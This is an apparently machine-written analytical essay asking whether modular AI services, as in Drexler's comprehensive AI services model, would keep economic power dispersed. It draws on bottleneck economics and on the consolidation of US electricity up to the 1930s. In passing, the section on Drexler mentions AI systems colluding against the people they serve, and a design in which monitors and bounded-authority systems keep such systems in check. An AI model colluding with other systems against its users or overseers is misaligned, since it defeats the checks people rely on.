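# Modular Technologies That Came Under Concentrated Control, as Precedents for AI Services

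## What "modular" means, and the hope placed in modular AI services

A technology is modular when people can change or replace its parts separately, because the parts meet at fixed interfaces. A lamp works on current from any power station on the grid, and a program written for one operating system runs on computers from many makers. Modular designs have often failed to spread economic power, although it is natural to expect that they would, since they let many firms each supply one piece. Electricity, telephony, personal-computer operating systems, cloud computing and the commercial web all had separable parts or many suppliers, but in each a few owners came to control something that the rest needed.

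These histories bear on a current debate about AI. Some writers expect advanced AI to arrive as many separate services, each doing a limited task, and some of them hope this will keep power dispersed. Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, for example, calls for open systems that thousands of developers can combine and extend, instead of closed platforms where newcomers need a gatekeeper's permission to innovate. The researcher Eric Drexler published the fullest account of AI as a collection of services in 2019. How much hope his account can support depends partly on what "modular" implies about power, which is less than it may seem.

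### Four properties

Writers on technology often treat four properties as one. A system is *modular* if its design allows its parts to be replaced separately. Its interface is *open* if anyone may build to it without a rival's permission, which is a matter of rights as much as of engineering. It is *decentralised* if many operators run it. Control over it is *dispersed* if no firm or small group can dictate the terms on which others use something they need.

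An inkjet printer is modular because its owner can replace an empty cartridge with a new one, but control over the ink supply can still be concentrated. Some manufacturers close the interface by putting a chip on the cartridge and programming the printer to reject any cartridge whose chip it does not recognise. Operation is highly decentralised, since millions of households run their own printers, yet a manufacturer that locks its printers in this way can set the price of ink for everyone who has already bought one. The cost of switching to another brand of printer limits how much it can charge. Control can also be dispersed when a product is not modular. A loaf of bread has no replaceable parts, but no baker can dictate its price in a town with a dozen bakeries.

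Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023), part of the series that Internet engineers use for specifications and debate, gives a precise definition of centralization, the opposite of dispersed control. Centralization is the state in which one party, or a few acting together, can watch, capture or control how an Internet function runs and who uses it, or can "extract rent" from it, while outsiders cannot. A party may be a person, a group or a corporation. Rent here means income above what a supplier could earn if customers had good alternatives. The definition also works for other technologies if "Internet function" is replaced with "electricity supply" or "AI model". "Concentrated control" is a clearer name for what it describes, because "centralization" also suggests a single machine in the middle.

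Nottingham sets aside that second meaning, technical centralization, in which one machine or link is a single point of failure. Engineers can fix this by spreading the work over several components, but the same few parties may still have control. A large cloud provider, for example, has good reason to build in spare capacity, but it generally still runs on one body of code under one administration. With email, anyone can set up a server and exchange messages with others, so the interface is open and there are many operators. But if a large operator decides that a small one's mail is unwanted, the small one has little recourse. Nottingham therefore argues that decentralized technical standards may be necessary for dispersed control but are not sufficient.

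Nottingham treats centralization as a continuum, and his definition does not imply that centralization is bad. For example, the system that turns Internet names into addresses needs a single agreed source of truth, and a large supplier may pass its savings on to users. He considers concentration most worrying where few people think it necessary or beneficial, where nothing holds the controlling party to account, and where users find that party hard to displace.

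"Control" of AI can mean several things. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates concentration in developing models, in providing services, and in deciding what AI systems do. For example, a handful of firms might develop all the leading models and license them to many hosts, while billions of users choose the tasks. One reader objected that the three form a chain, because whoever holds the models or the hardware can cut everyone else off. The essay's author replied that a host that depends on its customers' payments cannot afford to cut them off, and gave the example of Amazon, which rents out servers and leaves customers largely free to run what they like on them. Contracts and laws could bind such a host further. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which can mean choosing the task or setting the price and conditions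 of access. A customer may choose tasks freely but have no say over price and conditions, which are the kind of control the RFC 9518 definition covers.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a model of advanced AI that starts from what AI does for its users. Drexler calls the model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Examples include translating a sentence, designing an aircraft, and searching for security flaws. "Comprehensive" means that the range of services expands toward every task people want done, including developing new services. General intelligence is then a property of the whole pool of services, and no single service needs to have it. Drexler argues against the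 view of advanced AI as a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself, becomes far more capable than people, and acts in the world on goals of its own.

One of Drexler's reasons for expecting such a pool to consist of task-focused parts comes from software engineering. Programmers manage complexity by dividing a large function into smaller ones and defining each by what it does and how other programs call it, so that they can rewrite the inside of one part without disturbing the others. He expects AI developers, who work in the same setting, to do the same. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers needs vision, planning, speech recognition and speech interpretation, and its makers build these as distinct components and join them. Drexler stresses that this structure comes from combining existing parts, so nobody has to divide a unitary mind to get it. He notes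 the criticism that differentiated systems could be expensive to develop, and answers that this should be judged by how AI research and development actually proceeds.

His other main reason is that unrelated kinds of knowledge can be learned separately. Organic chemistry and financial management have little in common, so people learn them separately and in parallel, and firms employ different specialists for each. Drexler expects this to be efficient for machines too. He points to a translation system from 2017 in which one component passed fragments of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The networks had similar designs but came to specialise in different aspects of meaning and grammar during training. This suggests that even a task that looks indivisible may benefit from being divided among specialists. However, he does not expect the parts to be tiny,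 and writes that complex services will be "neither atomized nor monolithic".

The claim about competition rests on this structure. Engineers who build something complex commonly seek several proposals, compare them, send them out for independent review, and sometimes have a "red team" attack a design that a "blue team" defends. Each practice needs independent participants. Drexler argues that the services model supplies them naturally, because developers can produce many different systems for proposing, criticising and testing, and can examine each one separately before combining them. The single-agent picture does not supply them, according to an argument he reports, because several very capable agents with the same knowledge and objectives would reason so much alike that a second would add no real check on the first. Diversity among systems also makes it harder for them to collude against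 the people they serve.

The argument concerns competition between AI systems, regardless of who owns them. One company could train one system to propose a design, another to criticise it and a third to test the result. The checks that Drexler describes could still work if the three systems were sufficiently independent in training and purpose, even though the company would have a monopoly on all three services.

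Drexler has since updated the model in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, he concedes that he had "no idea" in 2019 how strong and general large language models would become. He fits them into his model as coordinators that understand a request, keep track of its context and hand parts of the work to specialists, which makes generality one more speciality. His example is Biomni, a biomedical system from a group at Stanford, in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

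*Orchestrating Intelligence* also argues that a given amount of computation can train more parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) in total if they are divided among smaller models. The computation needed to train a model grows with the number of its parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, and the best results come from increasing the two in step. The computation therefore rises roughly as the square of the number of parameters, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a hundredth as much. By this rule, the computation that trains one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. The 100 models would have ten times as many parameters in total as the single large one, and the 10,000 would have a hundred times as many.

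Building a specialist model takes computing power, but it also takes people who know where the model would be useful, can choose its training data and can recognise its mistakes. Those people work mostly in hospitals, universities and engineering departments. Drexler thinks it is becoming easier for them to build models, because AI assistants can guide them through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on specialised material. Cardiologists would make cardiology models, and models from different groups would check one another. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes this as AI flowing around "the bottleneck of centralized model development", which is as close as Drexler comes to the hope that modular AI will disperse power. In the same essay, he also warns that a model specialising in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its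 own.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on the series that was online by January 2026, extends the design to large undertakings. Competing models draw up plans, and other models criticise them. People choose among the plans, specialised systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets and limited authority, and monitors report problems so that the plans can change. Drexler also argues that if AI could make total resources a thousand times greater, the difference between holding 50% and 90% of them would matter less to each party than the danger of losing the expansion altogether. He claims only that this would "blunt" the incentive to gamble everything on dominance, and he adds that abundance does not by itself make anyone secure.

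Drexler's 2019 report is about what AI systems will be able to do and how people can use them safely, and it does not offer a theory of market structure. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his later look back, describes the report's aim as widening a discussion of safety that had centred on single agents. In the report, Drexler says that automated AI research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. He writes that more automation will probably increase the advantages of proprietary tools and large corporate resources, and that steeply accelerating progress could leave one leader far ahead. He also expects developers to pool what many deployed systems learn, which favours centralised training. But he regards the organisation of the industry and the structure of the tasks as "only loosely coupled", and he does not predict how many firms will survive or which part of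 the system they will own.

*How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists economic concentration among the important questions on which he says little, along with the trend toward models so large that only a few developers can compete. It adds that he sometimes touches on several of the listed questions but does not focus on them. In *How lumpy AI services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) compares the report with Marx and Engels's expectation that a monopolist would take over each industry and that these monopolists would merge into a few giant firms. In Hanson's terms, Drexler argues that tasks are not "lumpy", meaning that they do not come in a few huge indivisible pieces. Even if tasks are divisible in this way, a few firms could still own most of the means to perform them.

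### The argument from precedent

The doubt about modular AI can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Earlier technologies with separable parts or many suppliers came under concentrated control.
2. The causes were features that modularity does not remove.
3. AI services have such features in at least one layer that users cannot avoid.
4. Control of that layer brings power over those who depend on it.

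Therefore, modularity alone will not keep power dispersed.

Premise 1 is a claim about history that does not cover every modular technology, and a list of cases chosen for their outcome would be weak support for a claim that all of them went the same way. The inference from past to future depends on Premise 2, because a resemblance between AI and the telephone network proves little unless the cause of concentration is present in both. A typical candidate is economies of scale, where the cost of each unit falls as one supplier produces more. Dividing a product into replaceable parts does not remove this saving in the production of any one part. Another candidate is the network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it.

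The third premise concerns AI itself. AI services rest on several layers, or levels of a system on which the levels above depend: chips, data centres, and often a foundation model, which is a large general model that a developer trains once at high cost and others use to build many different services. The premise requires only that one of these layers be a bottleneck, a part that the whole system needs and that currently has no good alternative. For example, ten thousand competing services could all run on the same scarce chips. Premise 4 then moves from a position in a market to power over people, and the strength of this claim depends on the kind of power meant. The ability to raise a price is a modest power compared with the ability to refuse service, favour one's own products, or influence a government. How long the owner can keep that power also matters.

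Under this conclusion, modularity may still help to disperse power when combined with other conditions, such as an open interface or a law that obliges an owner to serve its rivals, so the conclusion is not a forecast of monopoly. It also leaves Drexler's case for safety intact and is consistent with his 2019 report, which already holds that the structure of tasks does little to determine the structure of organisations. The argument challenges those who expect many services to mean many centres of power.

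## How separable parts can still have one gatekeeper

A company that owns a bottleneck can keep users dependent on it even when competing firms sell all the other parts of a product. Economists and management scholars broadly agree that such positions exist, which gives some initial support to Premise 2 of the argument from precedent. They disagree about how long these positions last and how the companies that hold them will treat the firms selling the other parts.

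### Bottlenecks and modules

A river with no bridge stops all the traffic on a road. Carliss Baldwin of Harvard Business School calls the river a *technical bottleneck*, a problem that limits the whole system until someone solves it. A bridge solves it, but if one owner controls the bridge and the right to charge a toll, the bridge becomes a *strategic bottleneck*, from which the owner can draw income for as long as people need to cross. In *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities*, Baldwin (2014) argues that firms create and capture value at a system's bottlenecks, which begin as technical problems.

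In *Capturing Value via Strategic Bottlenecks in Digital Exchange Platforms*, Baldwin (2021) says that a strategic bottleneck must be both essential and unique. If a toll bridge had a second bridge a mile downstream, travellers would need a bridge but not that particular one. If it were the only bridge for miles but travellers could find what they wanted on their own side of the river, few would pay to cross. In either case, the owner would have to lower the toll.

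A car tyre is a module but not a bottleneck, because many firms make tyres that fit and none can force drivers to accept its terms. A bottleneck may be a single module, several modules covered by one firm's patents, or the interface between modules. Baldwin points out that a firm can gain a strategic bottleneck by owning the "visible instructions" that other products must follow to work with its own. Dividing a product into modules can therefore create a bottleneck as well as remove one, since modules need interfaces and somebody may own them.

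### Why the design does not settle who owns what

The economist Richard Langlois finds no one-to-one relation between the design of a complex product and the structure of the industry that makes it. Langlois (2007), *Organizing the Electronic Century*, includes the case of early radio, whose equipment consisted of fairly separable parts. Before 1917, different companies held the patents on these parts. Marconi held the patent on one kind of vacuum tube and AT&T the patent on another, and tube development stood still while they fought in court. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which General Electric and the US Navy helped to set up in 1919, brought the main patent holders together. RCA obtained rights to more than 2,000 patents, including nearly all the important ones in radio, so it controlled the right to combine the parts even though they were as separable as before.

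Ownership can also shape design. Langlois observes that a firm with little competition may make most of the parts of a modular product itself, or choose a less modular design because it is more profitable. Baldwin gives technology somewhat more weight. In an online marketplace, for example, the programs that select advertisements, set prices and predict what a customer wants must exchange information within milliseconds, and a delay in one holds up the others, so Baldwin concludes that a single company can best run them together. But in an interview, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Designing Organizations Around Technology*, she says that technology does not make the outcome inevitable. A design makes some divisions of ownership impractical, and which of the others comes about depends on patents, contracts, mergers and laws.

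### A product with five layers

Suppose a product is worth 100 to its user and needs five layers, each of which costs 10 to supply. The total cost is 50, which leaves a surplus of 50. Competition keeps prices down to cost in four of the layers, so the user pays 40 for those. Only one firm supplies the fifth. It can charge up to 60 before the user would rather go without the product, and at 60 it takes the whole surplus while bearing a fifth of the cost.

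More competitors in the other four layers would not help the user, because prices there are already at cost. Greater efficiency in those layers might not help either. If each layer's cost fell from 10 to 5, the user would pay 20 for the four, and the sole supplier of the fifth could raise its price to 80.

If a rival enters the fifth layer with the same cost of 10, the layer is as essential as before but now has two suppliers. Each can win customers by undercutting the other until the price reaches 10. The user then pays 50 for the product and keeps the entire surplus. The two firms might compete less hard, in which case the price would settle somewhere between 10 and 60.

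Suppose instead that no rival appears, but the product is still worth 85 without the fifth layer. A user who buys only the other four layers pays 40 and comes out 45 ahead. To match this, the complete product can cost at most 55, so the sole supplier can charge no more than 15. Its profit on each sale drops from 50 to 5. If the product is worth 90 or more without the layer, the profit disappears.

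Several layers may each have a sole supplier. According to Baldwin's *Capturing value by controlling bottlenecks in open platform systems*, the owners of the unique and essential components then divide the surplus among themselves. This can be worse for users than a single gatekeeper, because each owner adds its own markup and ignores the sales that the others lose as a result. Augustin Cournot gave this explanation in 1838, and the economist Joseph Farrell and the law professor Philip Weiser repeat it in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (2003).

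If 100 possible users valued the five-layer product at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100, a firm that owned two bottleneck layers would earn most by pricing the whole product at 75, and 25 people would buy it. If the two layers had separate owners, the price would rise to about 83 and only about 17 people would buy. The owners' combined profit would also fall, from 625 to about 556. Spreading bottlenecks among several owners is therefore no substitute for competition within each bottleneck.

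### Christensen on where profit moves

In the example, users gain the surplus when a rival enters the fifth layer. Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor who developed the theory of disruptive innovation, argued that profit more often moves to a neighbouring layer. He reasoned that while products are not yet good enough for their customers, an integrated firm with its own private design has the advantage. In a 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), he explained that standard interfaces take freedom away from engineers, who then cannot get the best possible performance. But products tend to improve faster than customers can use the improvements. Once products are good enough, firms win business through speed and customisation instead, for which modular designs are better suited.

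According to *OSBC2004*, a set of notes on the same talk, Christensen said that the money then shifts from the firm that assembles the product to the makers of components and subsystems. He described a "law of conservation of modularity", under which either the whole system or its parts must be adaptable so that the other can perform at its best. He placed the profit at the borders of the modular layer. His example was SOAP, a standard format for messages between programs. He expected nobody to make money from SOAP itself, but thought that services communicating through it might. *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, by Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, opens with IBM's decision in the early 1980s to buy its operating system and processor chips from other companies, after which Microsoft and Intel took most of the computer industry's profits.

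The arithmetic of the five layers does not require profit to move this way. When a rival enters the fifth layer, the other four remain competitive and users keep the gain. Christensen's claim holds only if some neighbouring layer is still hard to do well, so that a firm with its own non-standard design can outperform the rest. That condition is plausible for young technologies, where something usually falls short of what customers want, and less so for mature ones. If he is right, any gatekeeper's position also looks temporary. He warned firms against aiming for a fixed place in the chain of production, because the profit would be gone by the time they arrived.

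### Why an owner may leave the other layers open

The owner of a bottleneck often profits by encouraging other firms to build on it. Farrell and Weiser illustrate this with a company that has a monopoly on a games console (the platform), for which other firms can make games (the applications). If game makers compete, each user values the console at $100. If the console company takes over games, they become more expensive or less varied, and the console is worth only $70. The company might earn $20 per user from its monopoly on games, but it would have to cut the console's price by $30, leaving it $10 worse off. If it could instead make a few good games that broke even and raised the console's value to $105, it would gain $5 per user.

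The principle of *internalizing complementary efficiencies* comes from the Chicago School of antitrust economics, whose members were sceptical of rules that force firms to open their platforms. A platform monopolist can profit from good applications by charging more for the platform, so it has reason to want them cheap and plentiful. The sole supplier of the fifth layer was in the same position when the other four became cheaper. A shrewd gatekeeper would therefore try to attract many thriving independent firms, so their presence is poor evidence that nobody controls the system.

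Farrell and Weiser then list eight exceptions, in which a monopolist may close its platform even though openness would create more value. One arises when a regulator caps the price of the platform but not of the applications. The owner cannot collect the full value of good applications through the capped price, so it has a motive to take over the applications and profit from them directly. Another arises when the owner wants to charge different customers different markups. For example, streaming video makes a cable company's Internet connection worth more to subscribers, but it also competes with the premium channels that the company sells to its keenest viewers. The company may block streaming to protect those sales.

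Bargaining can fail as well. An inventor who needs access to a platform may never reach a deal with its owner, or may have to license the invention for very little, and other inventors who foresee this will not bother inventing. Some owners also misjudge their interests. Farrell and Weiser report that businesspeople are often reluctant to help outsiders compete with their own products, even when helping would be profitable.

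Fear of regulation is another reason to stay closed. Farrell and Weiser imagine a platform owner that can earn $10 per customer by keeping applications to itself. Opening the platform would add either $6 or $12 to its value, with equal probability. If the owner may close the platform again after learning which, it can expect $12 half the time and $10 the other half, an average of $11, so it should try opening. If the law would make it stay open, the average is only $9, so it will stay closed.

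Potential competition is the exception that bears most directly on lasting control. An application that is useful to a platform today may later help to replace it, as Microsoft feared Netscape's web browser would do to Windows. Application makers may also become rivals themselves. When a US court struck down rules that had kept Hollywood studios out of network television, studios that had been supplying programmes launched three new networks. And if the platform's owner also controls the applications, a newcomer has to enter both markets at once. The US Justice Department made this argument against General Electric, whose licences stopped hospitals from servicing one another's medical scanners. It said that without the restriction, hospital staff could have learned to service other brands, and a new scanner maker would not have needed its own repair network.

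### The case that modularity erodes large firms

So far the bottleneck has stayed in place while firms around it have entered and left. *Design Rules* (2000), by Baldwin and Kim Clark, gives reasons to expect more change. According to a summary of the book on the podcast The Innovation Show, modularity lets designers replace a part with a better one later and makes room for whole groups of specialist firms. Each possible replacement is an option in the financial sense, a right to make a change without an obligation to do so.

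Modularity is valuable because it lets a maker accept or reject each new design separately. Suppose a product has two parts, and a new design for either part is equally likely to add 10 to the product's value or subtract 10. If the maker must adopt both new designs or neither, it gains only when both succeed, which happens a quarter of the time and adds 20. The expected gain is 5. If the parts are modules, the maker can keep each success and discard each failure, and the expected gain is 10. With two independent attempts at each part, it rises to 15. Langlois, following Baldwin and Clark, concludes that such experiments are worth more in a market than inside one large firm. A newcomer can contribute by knowing only one part, and so needs far less money and expertise than a maker of the whole product.

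Langlois adds a historical reason to expect large firms to break up, which he called the "vanishing hand" in 2003. The name alludes to the historian Alfred Chandler's "visible hand", meaning the managers who coordinated production inside big corporations. Langlois argues that those corporations grew because they could organise a new product when its parts were not yet cheaply available from outside suppliers. As the economy grows, trade spreads and technical knowledge accumulates, specialists appear who can supply the parts, and firms stop making everything themselves. He attributes this more to general economic growth than to anything specific to digital technology.

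Outsiders may also attack the bottleneck directly. Baldwin lists four ways to do this in her draft chapter on open platforms. They can offer a substitute or reverse-engineer the component to build a compatible copy. They can also sell products that run on several platforms, so that users depend less on any one of them, or absorb the owner's platform into a larger one. But the owner has defences. For example, customers who have written its interfaces into their own software must rewrite that software before they can leave.

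The case for erosion is a strong account of how firms become more specialised, but specialisation does not necessarily disperse control. Langlois names Intel, Microsoft, Dell and Cisco as large firms that do much less in-house than their predecessors did. By Christensen's account, Intel and Microsoft took most of the computer industry's profits. An industry can move from a few firms that each make everything to many firms that each make one thing, and still have a single supplier in a layer that all the others need. Langlois also argues that a modular design needs competition to realise its value, and he gives RCA's radio patents as a case where a large firm prevented this. His theory therefore does not imply that modularity creates competition by itself.

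### What each view leads one to expect

| View | What should happen in a modular industry | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwin on strategic bottlenecks | Profit and control collect wherever one owner holds an essential and unique part | Large profits persist in a layer where users have several equally good suppliers |
| Christensen and colleagues | When one layer becomes a commodity, profit moves to a neighbouring layer that is still hard to do well | A layer becomes a commodity and users keep the gain, with no new profitable layer nearby |
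| Farrell and Weiser | The owner welcomes products that add value to its layer, and closes it mainly when an exception applies, such as a capped price or a threat to its position | Owners regularly shut out useful products when none of the exceptions applies |
| Baldwin and Clark, with Langlois | Specialists enter one layer after another, and large integrated firms do less in-house | Cheap entry and wide markets persist, but integrated firms keep making most of the parts |

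Every row of this table is compatible with rivals entering four layers out of five, so the number of firms in an industry cannot decide between the views. What happened in the fifth layer can. If rivals entered it within a few years and the owner's prices fell, modularity did much of what its advocates hope for. If the owner held on for decades while firms flourished in the other layers, the historian has to find out whether a cost, a law or customers' difficulty in leaving kept rivals out.

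## Electricity and economies of scale

Around 1900, thousands of companies, towns and factories in the United States generated their own electricity. By 1930, most of the country's power came from companies that belonged to a few large groups, although the parts of the system were as separable as before. The industry became concentrated because large plants made cheaper power, state laws kept new rivals out, and financiers found ways to control many companies with little money. These causes acted at different times and on different parts of the industry.

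### A dispersed industry

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York opened in 1882 with 59 customers. It was a central station, a plant that sells electricity to the public over its own wires. Edison's stations supplied direct current at the low voltage that lamps needed, and at low voltage, long wires waste much of the power as heat. Harold Platt, a historian of Chicago's electricity supply, says in PBS's *Interview with Loyola University Professor Harold Platt for Program Two* that early stations reached about half a mile. Samuel Insull, once Edison's secretary, took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892. In *The Development Of The Central Station*, an address to engineering students in about 1898, he still put the economic limit for direct current at a mile and a half.

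A large city therefore had room for many companies. In Chicago, two competed for the business district, while others strung alternating-current wires through the outlying neighbourhoods. Many users generated their own electricity. The Bureau of the Census' *Central Electric Light and Power Stations* (1910) counted 3,620 central stations in 1902 and estimated that factories, hotels and other businesses ran another 50,000 "isolated" plants. Some of these were bigger than many central stations, and some owners ran a wire next door and sold their surplus power.

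Engines, generators, lamps and motors were modular, so a buyer could choose each one independently. But equipment made for one type of current often would not run on another, and the networks were unconnected, so nobody could draw power from a distant station.

### How converters joined the networks

The power lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, so the loss falls to a hundredth. Alternating current suits long lines because a transformer can raise its voltage at the power station and lower it near the customer. But city centres already had direct-current networks, and replacing them would have meant scrapping motors and other equipment that still worked.

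The rotary converter, a spinning machine that turned alternating current into direct current, removed the need to choose between the two. It is David and Bunn's main example of a "gateway technology", a device that joins incompatible subsystems, in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (1991), the French version of a 1988 article. They stress the converter's influence on the spread of alternating current and the displacement of direct current in the United States between 1890 and 1910.

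Platt's *The Electric City* (1991) describes how this worked in Chicago. At the 1893 World's Fair, the manufacturer Westinghouse used a converter to run an elevated railway from alternating-current generators. In 1897, Insull's new Harrison Street plant began sending alternating current at about 2,300 volts to a smaller station on Twenty-seventh Street, where converters turned it into direct current for nearby homes and businesses, which kept their existing equipment. By 1900 the same cables carried 9,000 volts, according to Insull's *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution* (1916). The company could then shut down the generators in a small station and use the building as a substation, which only receives and converts power.

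The adapter let different equipment coexist, so customers could keep what they had, but it did not protect small suppliers. Distance had shielded the small stations from competition, and once a remote plant could supply the same streets, they had to match its costs.

### Why large plants were cheaper

Chicago Edison's first station stood among the offices it served, where it had no room to expand and carts had to bring coal through crowded streets. It burned 10 to 14 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour. According to Platt, the company's Harrison Street station needed only 3 to 5 pounds. That station was beside the river, so engineers could use cold water to condense the exhaust steam, which created a vacuum and let the engines get more work from the same fuel. Boats and trains delivered coal to the site.

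Steam turbines increased the advantage of large power stations. Piston engines pounded their foundations harder as they grew, but turbines ran smoothly and could be much larger. General Electric had an experimental turbine of no more than 500 kilowatts when it asked Insull to order one of 1,000. He insisted on 5,000. If the machine failed, General Electric would bear the cost of the turbine and Insull's company the cost of installing it. The turbine worked, and the Fisk Street station opened with it in 1903. A few years later, Insull's company scrapped its first four turbines and replaced them with 12,000-kilowatt machines. The replacement cost more than a million dollars and, by Insull's estimate, paid for itself in about three years. The capacity of the company's largest generating unit grew from 160 kilowatts in 1887 to 35,000 by 1915.

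Across the United States, the heat that power plants used to generate a kilowatt-hour fell from 92,500 British thermal units (Btu) in 1902 to 20,700 in 1932. A kilowatt-hour is equivalent to about 3,400 Btu, so the average plant went from turning less than 4% of its fuel's energy into electricity to more than 16%. Larger scale explains only part of this gain, because a new engine would have been more efficient than an old one of the same size. Insull credited his own company's savings partly to better engines and turbines, and partly to closing small stations and concentrating production.

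### Load factor and load diversity

In the 1898 address, part of which appeared in the Scientific American Supplement, Insull told the students that the largest cost was interest on the money invested in plant and wires, not fuel. A gas company could fill its storage tanks overnight, but an electricity company had to generate nearly all its power at the moment of use. It therefore needed enough capacity for the busiest moment of the year, and paid interest on that capacity all year.

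The *load factor*, which is average demand divided by highest demand, measures how well a company uses its capacity. Insull gave about 7% for a small clothing shop, 25% for a large dry goods store and 48% for an all-night restaurant. His comparisons imply a little under 4% for an office building. At $30 a year in interest per kilowatt of capacity, a customer who uses one kilowatt for 100 hours a year costs the company 30 cents in interest per kilowatt-hour, while one who uses it for 3,000 hours costs it one cent. Insull thought it absurd to charge both the same price. His company adopted a British meter that recorded each customer's highest demand as well as total use. It also offered low rates to customers who would use power when others did not, such as ice makers at night.

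*Load diversity* is the difference in timing between customers' peaks. In the example below, a factory needs the most power during the day and a group of homes needs the most in the evening. Each kilowatt of capacity costs 24 cents a day, and running costs, including fuel, are 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

| | Factory alone | Homes alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (8 hours) | 100 kW | 20 kW | 120 kW |
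| Evening (8 hours) | 40 kW | 100 kW | 140 kW |
| Night (8 hours) | 10 kW | 30 kW | 40 kW |
| Energy used per day | 1,200 kWh | 1,200 kWh | 2,400 kWh |
| Capacity needed | 100 kW | 100 kW | 140 kW |
| Load factor | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| Capacity cost per kWh | 2.0 cents | 2.0 cents | 1.4 cents |
| Total cost per kWh | 3.0 cents | 3.0 cents | 2.4 cents |

Two separate suppliers need 200 kilowatts of capacity between them, but a joint supplier needs only 140. Its cost per unit is a fifth lower even though its generators are no more efficient. A newcomer that supplied only the homes would have costs of 3 cents per unit, so the joint supplier could charge the homes up to 3 cents without losing them.

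Insull applied the same reasoning to the whole country in 1916. He calculated that if every settled area used electricity for all its power, the separate peaks would add up to 68 to 70 million horsepower, but the highest combined demand would be only about 47 million. He also described a city where demand peaked in the afternoon and surrounding territory where it peaked in the morning, each supplied by a different organisation. He estimated that combining their generation would save between six and seven million dollars. Insull was promoting consolidation when he produced these figures, and his national estimate applies Chicago's pattern of use to places that might have differed.

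This cost advantage also does not require a single owner. If two companies each served half the factory's demand and half the homes', each would need 70 kilowatts and have costs of 2.4 cents. A company gains from serving customers who use power at different times, but it gains less from each new group as its mix improves. Separate owners can also connect their networks and share capacity. Britain did this from the late 1920s, when a public board built a national grid and directed the output of the main power stations, which kept their existing municipal and private owners.

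### Buying out the rivals

Insull began consolidating Chicago's electricity companies before most of these savings existed. In 1892, as Platt recounts, he asked General Electric to sell generating equipment to no one else in the county, and its president agreed. General Electric held nearly all the important patents that Westinghouse did not, so a rival with the city's permission to lay wires would have had little generating equipment to connect to them. By January 1893, Insull had also arranged to buy his main competitor for $2.2 million, of which only $1.2 million was for tangible property.

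Between 1892 and 1898, Chicago Edison bought 15 companies and plants for a total of $2.7 million. Nearly half of this was for "goodwill", the part of the price above the value of the property. Chicago Edison usually scrapped the equipment and connected the customers to its own lines, so it was largely paying for customers, permits and the removal of competitors. An economic depression made many owners more willing to sell.

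Insull gained control through patents and purchases before the savings from larger plants arrived, which counts against a simple story in which efficient plants drove out inefficient ones. Chicago Edison took over its main rival more than four years before it used rotary converters and a decade before Fisk Street opened. Platt notes that even Harrison Street could not make power cheaply enough to undercut businesses that generated their own. Insull planned Harrison Street partly to replace his rival's generators, so he may have bought the company because he expected later savings.

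Insull's control of equipment soon helped him again. In 1897, Chicago's city council gave a company that existed only on paper a 50-year franchise to supply electricity. The politicians behind the company hoped Insull would pay a high price to remove the threat. But he controlled the key patent licences, so the company posed little threat, and they sold it to him cheaply. He then used its franchise to buy up the suppliers in the residential districts.

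### Control at a distance

In the next stage of consolidation, holding companies, which exist mainly to own shares in other companies, combined utilities whose power lines were not connected. Insull set up his first, Middle West Utilities, in 1912. In the PBS interview, Platt gives two reasons for this structure: the industry had grown too large for one person to own a controlling share directly, and a central office could provide financial and engineering services more efficiently than each local company could.

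Owners of holding companies could control large assets with little money because only some investors had votes. Suppose a local electricity company has assets of $100 million, funded by $75 million from bonds and non-voting shares and $25 million from voting shares. Anyone who owns slightly more than half the voting shares, worth about $12.5 million, controls the company. A holding company buys those shares and raises the money in the same proportions, so its own voting shares are worth about $3.1 million and half of them cost about $1.6 million. A second holding company buys that half, again raising three-quarters of the money from investors without votes, so half of its voting shares cost about $200,000. Whoever owns them controls $100 million of power plants and wires with an investment of about 0.2% of that amount.

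Real groups came close to this. *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, notes that in 1931 the owners of five groups controlled them through common stock worth less than 1% of the groups' assets. Some local companies had more than ten layers of ownership above them.

Published figures for the concentration of the industry differ because they count different numbers of groups and measure different things.

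| Number of groups | Share | What it is a share of | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.5% | Electricity generated by private utilities | 1929–1932 |
| 8 | 73% | The investor-owned electricity business | 1932 |
| 16 | 76.4% | Electricity generated by private utilities | 1929–1932 |
| 40 | 89% | US power output | 1931 |

The figures for three and sixteen groups come from a Federal Trade Commission investigation cited by the SEC staff. The sixteen groups' share of all US generation was probably nearer 72% than the "more than 75%" given in other accounts, because private utilities produced about 94% of the total in 1932. The figure for eight groups, which histories of the industry often repeat, is harder to interpret because "business" could mean output, customers or assets. The figure for forty groups comes from a 1932 book by James Bonbright and Gardiner Means, as reported in *The 'Death Sentence,'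 Organizations, and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2014). All four figures are for groups under common control, which may have contained dozens of legally separate companies.

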